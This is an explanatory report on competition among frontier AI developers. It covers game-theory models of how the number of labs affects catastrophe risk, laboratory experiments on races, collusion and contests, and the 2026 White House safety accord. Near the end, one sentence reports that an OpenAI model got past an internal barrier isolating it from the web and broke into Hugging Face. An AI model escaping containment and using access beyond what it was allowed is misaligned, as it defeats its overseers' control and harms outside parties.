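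Extra resources per firm lower the risk of doom when the number of firms is below the critical number and raise it when the number is above, as the two pools show. Below the critical number, firms expect to gain from the race, and extra resources make them expect that gain sooner. They then have more to lose from finishing carelessly, so they spend a larger share of their resources on safety. Above the critical number, firms expect to lose from the race, and extra resources make them expect that loss sooner, so each firm tries harder to end the race by winning it.

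This complicates proposals to limit AI companies' chips. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that having fewer resources always delays AGI, but if only a few firms are competing, a limit could make AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Dziuda suggests reducing the number of competitors and supporting the rest, so that they have the resources to work on both safety and new capabilities.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious publicly funded project can help, even though it adds a competitor. It might win safely, and it encourages private firms to be more careful. A simple count of competitors doesn't reflect this, because a careful newcomer raises it by as much as a reckless one.

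The model may also explain why some executives warn about AGI while spending billions to build it. When the number of racers is above the critical number, a company would rather nobody raced, but it gains nothing by dropping out alone. It could therefore sincerely support a rule that slowed everyone.

### Three companies and an assumed 75 per cent

Gan assigned numbers to a race of this kind, taking several from a scenario in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. The scenario has three frontier companies. At full speed, the move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40 per cent. These figures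 are the group's judgements, and the 75 per cent is an input to Gan's model, not a result.

Each lab in the model uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety and decides how to split the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. Slower research gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability, but it also leaves dangerous models in use for longer. On Gan's main figures, the extra learning matters more, so slower research reduces the risk.

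A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of every lab. If no catastrophe happens, one lab wins a commercial prize, such as market leadership. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds, but a slower lab can still win.

Gan measures risk as hazard, which adds up month by month. A total hazard of 1.39 means a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. At that level, if every lab took one more month, the total would fall by about 0.083 (8.3 per cent on Gan's scale), and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 per cent.

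The hurdle is how much hazard a month of delay must save before a lab will accept it:

hurdle = N × r + k × (N − 1) × p

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25 per cent. The value of a head start, k, is about 7.5 per cent a month, so a lab a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning. The prize's share of the industry's total value is p. Gan assumes the prize is worth three times as much as a lab without it, so p is 3 ÷ (3 + N).

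A lab that takes an extra month loses r because its payoff comes later, and k × (N − 1) × p ÷ N because its rivals become more likely to win. But it removes only one Nth of the hazard that the whole industry would remove by taking the month together. It therefore accepts the delay only if the industry-wide saving is at least N times its own loss. For three labs, that saving must be at least 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 per cent.

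As labs slow down, each extra month of delay reduces the hazard by less, and they stop slowing further when that reduction falls to the hurdle. A rule that sets the same research share for every lab doesn't change their odds of winning, so the hurdle under that rule is only r.

| | Hurdle, per month | Computing power spent on research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
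| Three labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule for three labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The row for three racing labs reflects Gan's assumption that they would spend half their computing power on research. Gan chose the value of k to produce that share. Half is at least realistic, since OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025. The model's results are in the other rows, which show what happens when the number of labs changes or a rule applies to all of them.

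The figure for four labs is less believable. In the model, they use 5 per cent of their computing power for safety and 95 per cent for research, which leaves none for customers. Gan leaves out revenue from customers, which real companies need to pay for their chips. Four labs already reach the model's 95 per cent ceiling on research, so adding a fifth does not change the risk.

The risk in Gan's model depends heavily on the cut-off for counting a company as a serious competitor. On Epoch AI's index for June 2026, a three-month cut-off gives two companies and a risk of 53 per cent, while a six-month cut-off gives four companies and a risk of 81 per cent.

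The common rule in the table is also extreme, because it almost stops research for years. If the rule could delay the end of the period by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be at least 47 per cent.

### A less dangerous starting point

Gan repeated the calculation with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the figure that the group Samotsvety Forecasting gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. A common rule would then lower the risk to 3.8 per cent, so the gap between racing and the rule would be 21 percentage points instead of 69. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates are typically lower, at 5 to 10 per cent, although they don't assume AI development as fast as in Gan's calculation.

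The lower figure also changes the explanation for the race. Labs go too fast partly because they want the prize and partly because each counts only a share of the danger it adds. In the 75 per cent case, labs with no prize to race for would use 0.33 per cent of their computing power on research, creating a 12 per cent risk. If they wanted the prize but each counted all the danger from its own research, they would use 3.1 per cent, creating a 33 per cent risk. The risk reaches half only when both motives are present.

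The prize's share of the gap depends on which motive Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the prize explains 65 per cent of the gap in the 75 per cent case and 44 per cent in the 25 per cent case. If catastrophe is less likely than Gan's main case assumes, making labs answer for the harm they cause matters more relative to reducing the rewards of winning.

If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, labs go faster than half speed whatever the value of k. Discounting and the uncounted danger would be enough on their own to make them do so.

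### When each lab adds its own danger

The table of hurdles assumes that extra labs don't add danger in themselves. If three labs become four and all work at the same speed as before, the total hazard stays the same and each lab accounts for a quarter of it instead of a third. This assumption isolates the effect of rivalry, but a fourth lab with its own models would presumably add some danger.

Gan also tried fixing the hazard that each lab adds at a third of the three-lab total, however many labs there are. The hurdle becomes:

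hurdle = 3 × r + 3 × k × (1 − 1 ÷ N) × p

| Labs | Part of the hurdle due to the prize | Whole hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 7.5% |

Beyond three labs, each one has less reason to race, because the prize is a smaller part of the industry's value and the share of its own danger that a lab can dismiss as somebody else's problem does not grow. Five labs would race no harder than two, but at the same speed they would create two and a half times as much hazard. In the cases Gan calculated, from one to five labs, total risk rises with every added lab.

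Polborn, who co-wrote the June paper, found yet another effect of the number of labs in an earlier model. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) concluded that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes everyone safer.

Each player in that model chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The least careful player therefore sets the risk for all. A careful player gains nothing from being more careful than its rivals, so all of them settle at the same level. In an example where risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, the chance of catastrophe is:

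risk = 1 ÷ (1 + N × (N + v) ÷ ((N − 1) × a × v))

Here v is the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and a is how much a stronger AI helps a player win. The table uses Polborn's value of 0.1 for v. An AI that is 10 per cent stronger raises a player's odds against a rival by a third when a is 3, and makes them 17 times as high when a is 30.

| Players | Risk when a is 3 | Risk when a is 30 |
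|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

With more rivals, a small increase in strength is less likely to decide the winner, so a player gains less by taking a risk. But, as Polborn points out, a catastrophe that kills the player is just as bad for that player however many others die too.

Extra players help only if they are no keener to win than the existing ones. The keenest player sets the level for everybody, so if a third player valued the prize twice as highly as the first two, the risk with a set to 3 would rise from 6.7 to 11.1 per cent. The formula gives the safest outcome in which no player wants to change course. There is always another such outcome in which everyone is totally reckless, because no player can reduce the risk by being careful alone.

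These models disagree mainly about where the danger comes from. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the danger depends on how careful the winner was, so a firm that expects to lose can mostly ignore its own carelessness. In Gan's second version, each lab can cause a separate disaster, and the dangers add up. In Polborn's model, the danger is a property of the technology. If one player's AI is safe at a given level of restriction, everybody else's is safe at that level too, and an equally careful newcomer adds no risk.

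Polborn's assumption fits disasters caused by a flaw in a method that every developer shares, but it fits poorly if they come from one company's mistakes, such as poor security or a rushed test. Gan's second version seems more realistic for mistakes of that kind. In that version, extra labs raise the total risk even when they make each lab a little more careful.

### One lab's restraint and shared findings

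In Gan's three-lab case, one lab that cut its research to the common rule's 0.06 per cent would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57 per cent. Its two rivals would cut their research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The lab would give up most of its chance of winning for about a quarter of the reduction in risk that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, competitors slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution, and every firm can end up better off. Gan finds that rivals' response to one lab's small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. With N labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N × (N − 2) times as much as a lab without it, and speed up if it is worth less. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times as much,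 and with four, more than eight times. A unilateral promise of caution therefore looks more useful in a race between two companies than in one among four.

Requiring more safety research helps less than one might expect. If every lab had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, racing labs would raise the share they spend on research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on research would cut it to 4 per cent. The White House accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so Gan concludes that it could lower the risk but would not slow the race.

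If every lab published its capability findings immediately, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule even with no limit on speed. Each discovery would help all labs equally, so no lab could improve its odds by moving faster. A lab's research would also move the whole industry forward, so the lab would consider all the danger its research added.

Real publication would fall well short of this. A lab that published three months late would keep a three-month lead, which in Gan's model raises its odds against a rival by about a quarter. Labs could also keep their best results private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they did publish. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, which is a serious omission when assessing a policy of sharing findings.

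### Releasing too early or waiting too long

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, examined when companies release a model rather than how fast they develop it. In their analysis, two firms each decide whether to deploy now or test privately and perhaps deploy later. Deployment shows whether the product is safe. If it isn't, the firm withdraws the product and pays for part of the harm. If it is, a firm that deployed early keeps more than half the market when its rival follows.

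Competition can make both firms release too soon, but it can also make them wait, each hoping to learn from the other's experience. The table applies the paper's payoffs to invented numbers. The whole market is worth 1 in each of two periods. The technology has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, in which case deploying it causes a loss of 11, which the firms split if both have deployed. The firms use the same methods, so either both products are safe or neither is.

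| In the first period | Tests catch every fault, early firm keeps 80% | Tests miss some faults, early firm keeps 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.45 each | 0.32 each |
| One deploys | 0.52 for it, 0.18 for the other | 0.30 for it, 0.41 for the other |
| Both deploy | 0.35 each | 0.35 each |

In the left-hand column, a firm does better by deploying early whatever its rival does. Both therefore deploy early and earn 0.35, when they could have earned 0.45 if both had waited. In the right-hand column, going first brings less of an advantage, and a firm can learn whether its product is safe by watching its rival's. Both therefore wait and earn 0.32, when they could have earned 0.35 by deploying together.

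Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of an unsafe product rises, firms go from rushing to holding back too much. When the chance is higher still, they stay out, as they would if they were acting together. Rushing is more likely when the early firm gains a bigger advantage and when the two technologies are more alike. Sometimes it is stable for both firms to wait and also stable for both to rush, and in those cases they rush only because each fears that the other will.

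These comparisons count only the firms' profits and leave out the public's interests. If a failure would do great harm to society, Choi and colleagues usually find that it is best for neither firm to deploy early, so the public loses nothing when the firms hold back. They also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more damage. That assumption fits a faulty medical chatbot better than the catastrophes in Gan's model, from which nobody recovers.

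For a single firm, Choi and colleagues calculate a liability that makes it deploy when society would want it to:

liability = total harm ÷ (1 + C)

where C is the customers' benefit for each unit of the firm's profit. If an accident would do 100 units of harm and customers gain 4 for every 1 the firm earns, the firm should pay 20. Making it pay for all the harm would discourage it too much, because it doesn't receive all the benefit. Two competing firms could still rush under this rule, so governments would also need to reduce the advantage of going first or regulate releases directly.

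### For and against having fewer competitors

Gan's model gives the clearest numerical case for consolidation. In it, a merger that reduced the number of labs from three to two would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent. Going from five labs to four would not lower it, because labs would put every chip they could into research in either case. The United States has five large developers, so one merger might have little effect, although it would still lower the total risk in the version of the model where each lab adds its own danger.

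A single lab would have the same hurdle as the common rule, 0.25 per cent, and would move just as slowly. But the usual reasons for wanting competition apply to AI too. Rival companies try more ideas and have to offer customers better products or lower prices. Gan leaves out the benefits to customers. Choi and colleagues count them, but the two firms in their model split a market of fixed size and do not compete on price or offer different products.

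Competition can also improve some kinds of safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should lead companies to invest in preventing many types of accident, because safety is often hard to separate from product quality. Customers can leave a company whose model is unreliable, but they can't see how well it has prepared for a rare catastrophe, and the same paper finds that companies neglect the research needed to prepare for one. More rivals might therefore mean fewer everyday failures but a higher chance of disaster, and the race models cover only the disaster.

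Another argument for several competitors is that a lone winner might become too powerful. The insurance paper mentions the fear that a company with a decisive lead could turn economic dominance into political control. In Gan's model and the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a safe victory brings the winner a prize, and nothing the winner does with its position afterwards harms anyone. Someone who considers concentrated power as serious a danger as an accident could therefore accept all of Gan's calculations and still oppose a merger.

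Choi and colleagues discuss the risk of a single point of failure. If banks, hospitals and government agencies all depend on one model, a fault in it could disrupt them all at once. Forethought's *Our research*, a list of papers and proposals, includes the recommendation that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

Having several suppliers protects against this only if their models fail in different ways. Many products run on a handful of underlying models, and a developer that trains its model on a rival's outputs may copy some of the rival's faults. A hospital that buys from three companies could still, in effect, be relying on one system. Choi and colleagues include this similarity in their economic model, but only through its effect on when firms release their systems. They do not calculate the damage when many customers' systems fail together, and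 because their model has only two firms, they cannot show how many suppliers would be enough.

Gan's common rule would slow development as much as merging all three labs would, but customers could still choose among three companies, and no company would have sole control. The rule would work only if it bound every lab, because each would gain by speeding up while the others followed it.

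## Experiments on the number of players

Real people are less consistent than the firms in race models, so researchers also pay volunteers to play simplified races, markets and contests. One recent experiment is about AI, but every race in it had two players. The experiments that vary the number of players are about prices or spending, so they bear on AI safety only by analogy.

### An AI race between two players

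In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately. Against a safe rival, it earned 2.4 units and Safe earned 1; against an unsafe rival, it earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so the expected length was nine rounds.

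The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

| Maximum chance of a setback | Players | Unsafe choices, from round two |
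|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no difference. They added the 10 per cent version later, and players were somewhat less careful in it. Each player's general appetite for risk, judged from an earlier choice between gambles, did not predict Unsafe choices.

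The scoring may help to explain why such a large rise in risk had so little effect. In a nine-round race, two players who are always safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright, and the chance of a setback is only a ninth of the maximum. The player can then expect about 103 units when the maximum is 60 per cent and 99 when it is 90 per cent, so the temptation is almost the same in both cases.

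Players responded more to their rivals. In the main analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. A different statistical model, which the researchers had specified in advance, gave a smaller effect that just missed statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind made players reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Of the four versions of the main analysis that include position in the race, only one found a statistically significant effect of this kind. In that version, if both players had just chosen Safe, each step of a player's lead cut the odds of switching to Unsafe by about a quarter. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate has the opposite sign, meaning a bigger lead went with more Unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han looked at position and rivals' choices only after their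 planned tests had found nothing, so both results need confirming in a new experiment.

They then ran a simulation in which successful strategies spread, as in Han's earlier race model. When the maximum risk was 10 per cent, players who always chose Unsafe did best. At 60 per cent, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 per cent it was to start with Safe and then copy. The simulation reproduced the broad pattern of the experiment, but only when they added a lot of random behaviour. They had also chosen the simulation's strategies after seeing how people played, so the match is not independent evidence.

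Every race in the experiment and the simulation had two players, so neither can show how adding a third would change the results. If people copy any unsafe rival they see, a larger group is more likely to include someone who acts unsafely first and whom the others then copy. But a player might react less to one unsafe rival among four than to an only rival who is unsafe.

### Why two firms collude more easily than three

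Economists have tested the effect of the number of players much more thoroughly in markets. In a typical experiment, each player runs a firm and decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The firms would earn most together if they all limited their output, but each can gain by producing a little more while the others hold back. Tacit collusion means that the firms all limit their output without discussing it.

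Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, ran markets with two, three, four and five firms under the same rules. They found some collusion in markets with two firms. Markets with three firms tended to produce about what theory predicts when each firm pursues only its own profit, and firms in markets of four or five never colluded.

Horstmann (2016), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries*, put their results and those of other studies on a common scale and ran a similar experiment with 212 students. On this scale, 0 per cent is the outcome theory predicts for self-interested firms, and 100 per cent is full collusion. A negative figure means the firms competed harder than theory predicts.

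| Firms | Huck and colleagues, choosing quantities | Horstmann, choosing quantities | Horstmann, choosing prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 63% | 83% |
| 3 | 3% | 40% | 61% |
| 4 | 7% | 28% | 43% |
| 5 | −11% | – | – |

In both experiments, markets with two firms had the most collusion, but the results differed on how much remained in larger markets. Collusion in Horstmann's four-firm markets was still well above the theoretical prediction. It is hard to say why the results differed, because Horstmann's firms played for 60 rounds and those of Huck and colleagues for 25, and the markets also differed in other ways.

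Horstmann also compared nine earlier studies, including the one by Huck and colleagues. Markets with two firms were 26 to 35 percentage points more collusive than those with three, depending on the measure. He found no significant difference between three firms and four, though only three of the studies had tested both. In his own experiment, the drop in collusion from three firms to four, measured against the theoretical prediction, was also not significant.

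*Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018), the published version of this research, concludes more firmly that collusion falls when the number of firms rises from two to three, and again from three to four. This held whether firms chose prices or quantities, and whether they were equal or unequal. The result for unequal firms matters for AI because the leading companies differ in size and position. The difference in collusion between two firms and three is therefore well established, while the difference between three and four is smaller and depends more on the analysis.

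If AI developers behave similarly, going from two serious competitors to three or four would weaken restraint more than going from nine to 72. The choice of cut-off would then matter a great deal, since a three-month cut-off gave two companies on Epoch AI's index and a six-month cut-off gave four.

### Numbers or incentives

Adding firms to a market also changes how much each one can gain by colluding. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (Hanaki and Masiliūnas, 2021) tried to separate this effect from the effect of the number of firms itself. It used an index that divides a firm's gain from collusion by its extra gain from cheating on the others. In an ordinary market, the index was 0.89 with two firms and 0.64 with four, so firms had more reason to collude when there were only two.

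Hanaki and Masiliūnas then made each firm's profit depend on its rivals' average output instead of their total output, so that the index stayed at 0.64 however many firms there were. The 360 participants each played one kind of market for 20 rounds.

| Firms | Output, ordinary market | Output, equal incentives | Rounds in which a firm held back, equal incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102% | 98% | 5.8 |
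| 3 | – | 99% | 4.1 |
| 4 | 130% | 100% | 3.0 |

Output is given as a percentage of the amount theory predicts, so a higher figure means less collusion. In ordinary markets, four firms competed much harder than two. When incentives were equal, the difference in average output disappeared. Individual firms still held back more often in the two-firm markets, but output there varied more in both directions, so the average hardly changed.

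The number of AI developers may likewise matter mainly because it affects how much each could gain by rushing. If so, a rule that made rushing less profitable could do as much good as a merger. Two developers could also race as hard as four if the winner stood to gain enough.

Communication also helps firms collude. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) compared price-setting markets in which firms could communicate with ones in which they could not. Without communication, two firms got half of the way to full collusion on Horstmann's scale, four got 6 per cent of the way, and eight got 1 per cent. Communication raised profits for every number of firms, so low collusion among players who cannot talk is a poor guide to what larger groups can achieve when they can.

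### Spending too much to win

Contest experiments are closer to a race, because players spend money to win a single prize and nobody gets their spending back. In the usual version, a player's chance of winning is that player's share of all the money spent. If N players each try to maximise their expected earnings, theory predicts that each will spend:

spending = prize × (N − 1) ÷ N²

| Players | Predicted spending each, as a share of the prize | Predicted total |
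|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 22% | 67% |
| 4 | 19% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 89% |

Each player should spend less as more rivals join, because the same money buys a smaller increase in the chance of winning. Total spending should rise but never reach the value of the prize.

Lim, Matros and Turocy (2013) tested this with groups of two, four and nine in *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*. Average spending per player hardly changed with group size. The groups of nine spent almost three times the value of the prize in total. Each player spent about a third of the prize on average, more than three times the predicted amount.

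Lim and colleagues attribute this partly to mistakes. People's choices vary a lot, and in larger groups they paid even less attention to what would earn them most. Players in small groups who changed their spending usually moved towards the more profitable amount, while those in larger groups were as likely to move away from it as towards it.

Players in a contest can also limit their spending together, but again this seems to work best in pairs. Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2021) ran 25-round contests with two or three players for *Group Size and Matching Protocol in Contests*. Some people faced the same rivals throughout, and others got new ones at random each round. Everyone tended to spend too much. Keeping the same rivals reduced spending in groups of two but made no difference in groups of three.

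Baik and colleagues suggest that this is because a player in a pair can respond in kind to the other's high or low bids. In a group of three, a high bid meant to punish one rival also hurts the other, who may have done nothing wrong. Similarly, an AI company that speeds up in response to one careless rival could also put pressure on the careful ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether individuals spend less when they have more rivals, as theory predicts. Baik and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which people did. Overspending is a much more consistent finding, and Lim and colleagues report it in most laboratory contests.

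The contests run by Lim and colleagues give a reason to doubt the more reassuring race models. Polborn's conclusion that extra competitors make everyone safer depends on players taking fewer risks when a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner. In the contests, a little extra spending also improved a player's chance of winning by less as the group grew, but people hardly cut back. Still, nobody in those contests could cause a disaster, and the fear of one might restrain people more than the fear of wasting money does.

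### From volunteers to company boards

Most of the players were students or online volunteers, and the stakes were tiny. In the AI race experiment, bonuses could not exceed £5. A company's board has more time, more expert advice and far more to lose.

One study in Horstmann's comparison offers some evidence on whether business experience changes the results. It ran the same kind of market with students and with managers. On Horstmann's scale, students scored −15 per cent with two firms and −27 per cent with three, while managers scored −5 and −6 per cent. The managers competed slightly less fiercely, and the number of firms made almost no difference to them. The evidence is weak, because there were only 10 or 11 markets of each size, but it suggests that experiments with students could exaggerate the effect of the number of firms.

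Holding back also serves a different purpose, since firms that collude on price take money from their customers, whereas AI developers that agree to be careful could protect the public. But the participants face a similar difficulty, because each has to give up a private gain and trust the others to do the same. AI developers have an extra reason for restraint that firms in a price experiment lack, which is that they share a danger. The AI race experiment left out this shared danger too, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

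In other ways, restraint is probably harder for AI developers than for players in a laboratory. Players in these experiments usually saw what their rivals had done after every round, while a company cannot easily see how much testing a rival did before a release. The market experiments also had many similar rounds, so a firm could retaliate in the next round against a rival that cheated. If the first company to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, its rivals may not get a chance to retaliate.

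## Agreements among few and among many developers

Many voluntary agreements last because the members can retaliate against anyone who cheats. A firm has some reason to trust its rivals if it can punish them later for cheating. Economists use repeated games to work out how large a group can get before this threat stops working.

### Why numbers make agreement harder

Suppose n equal firms share a gain in every round as long as they all hold back. A firm that cheats takes the whole gain once, after which the others stop cooperating and nobody earns anything more. Firms value a gain in the next round at δ times the same gain now, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. A loyal firm's share of all the rounds to come is then worth (1 ÷ n) ÷ (1 − δ), compared with 1 for cheating. Cooperation can hold only if

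δ ≥ 1 − 1 ÷ n

Larger groups also contain more actors who could do harm alone. If each of n actors independently has a 5 per cent chance of taking a harmful step, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Actors | Lowest discount factor for cooperation | Chance that someone takes the harmful step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 14% |
| 6 | 0.83 | 26% |
| 40 | 0.98 | 87% |

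The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. If each round carries a 25 per cent chance that somebody builds AGI and ends the game, the factor cannot exceed 0.75. Even perfectly patient firms can then cooperate only in groups of four or fewer.

Faster detection can allow more firms to sustain an agreement, because a round lasts only until the others discover the cheating. If firms value a gain a year away at 70 per cent of the same gain today, up to three can cooperate when cheating takes a year to discover, and up to eleven when it takes three months.

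The condition assumes that the firms are equal, that they always discover cheating by the end of the round, and that they can still punish it. Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but not certain, because a firm that expects the others to cheat does best by cheating too.

The calculation about harmful steps illustrates the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named and analysed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The curse can affect even well-meaning actors, because they may disagree about whether a step such as publishing a risky method would do more good than harm.

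One remedy is for each actor to defer to the group. If six actors took the step only when at least four favoured it, the chance of a mistaken step would fall from 26 per cent to less than one in 10,000, provided their mistakes were independent. If developers all relied on the same flawed test and made the same mistake, the chance would be 5 per cent with or without a vote. Assuming the same 5 per cent chance for every developer also overstates the risk from small labs.

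Agreements among many parties can still work. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) accepts that cooperation is easier with few players, but gives the example of the Montreal Protocol, under which nearly every country helped phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. The parties could check whether its terms were being met.

### When two firms can keep to a slower pace

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to raise its capability, from a standstill to a maximum speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a slower, fixed speed. If either firm's capability goes above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits permanently. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability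 and shrinks as its rival's capability grows.

"Pacing" means that both firms advance only as fast as the threshold. In the simplest case, the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold, and the outcome depends on how it compares with two limits:

lower limit = (1 − g) × (a − b)

upper limit = (1 − g) × a

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' maximum speed. A firm's own full-speed progress raises its profit at rate a, and its rival's full-speed progress lowers that profit at rate b.

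If the risk is below the lower limit, both firms earn more by racing, and no agreement to pace would last. Between the limits, both firms would be better off pacing, but racing is stable too. Above the upper limit, pacing is stable and mutual racing is not, because a firm would gain by holding back for a while even if its rival never did.

An agreement could help most between the limits. Each firm would keep to it for fear of setting off a race, so the agreement would need no outside enforcement. But one firm can't bring it about by slowing down on its own. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead earns about 1.5 per cent less if it slows down first while its rival keeps racing.

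An agreement to limit the pace of AI development is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. A firm that cheats secretly gains a lead, and a rival that discovers this late cannot close the gap once both are moving at top speed. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger its lead and the greater its temptation to cheat.

The table applies their formulas to invented numbers. Full-speed progress by a firm raises its own profit by 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent. Safety advances at half the maximum speed, and firms discount the future at 12 per cent a year. The two limits are then 5 and 10 per cent.

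| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Stable outcomes if progress is visible | Longest hiding time at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Racing | None |
| 5.5% | Pacing or racing | 1.5 years |
| 6% | Pacing or racing | 3 years |
| 8% | Pacing or racing | 11 years |
| 12% | Pacing | Any |

These times are long because profits in the example change slowly. If every rate were ten times as high, the times would be a tenth as long, and three years would become less than four months.

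Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could let outside evaluators, such as METR, track their unreleased models, so that rivals would find out about cheating sooner. They model only two firms, so we cannot tell from their results how much a third would weaken restraint. They also assume that firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Firms that cared about the public would find pacing easier.

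### One company's promise and a call to slow down

Anthropic made a promise of restraint on its own in 2023, when its first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, the company dropped the unconditional form of that promise, arguing that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe if less careful developers carried on. Gan's race model gives this argument some support, because one lab's restraint in the model achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

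In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. A July statement signed by 1,386 people from frontier AI companies had already urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need.

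Some critics object that a company that slows down will be overtaken. Others, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. Horowitz has a stake in the question because his firm invests in AI start-ups, but so does Amodei, whose company was at or near the top of the main capability indices.

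Whether pacing would protect the leaders depends on its terms. In Fudenberg and Koh's version, the leader gives up its advantage by waiting for the follower to catch up. The critics' description would much better fit a rule that froze everyone's position or required approvals that only a large company could afford.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, did not adopt Amodei's proposal. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

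- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' and internal team's reports.

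The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no limit on speed, no penalties and no timetable. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea for the accord and circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the companies agreed to it. They probably agreed quickly because there were few of them and the accord asked for little that was new. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reported that the companies had already adopted several of its practices. Those practices don't always work. An OpenAI model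 had got past an internal barrier meant to isolate it from the web and then broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

The outside audits could help rivals trust one another, but Gan points out that companies don't have to publish the results. A company would still have to take its competitors' word that they were holding back.

How many serious competitors signed the accord depends on who counts as one. All four developers with a model within six months of the leader on Epoch AI's index in June 2026 signed. Of the nine with a model within a year of the leader, five signed, and Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek did not. Moonshot's absence matters most if competitors are judged by Artificial Analysis' index, where it was within three points of the leader in July.

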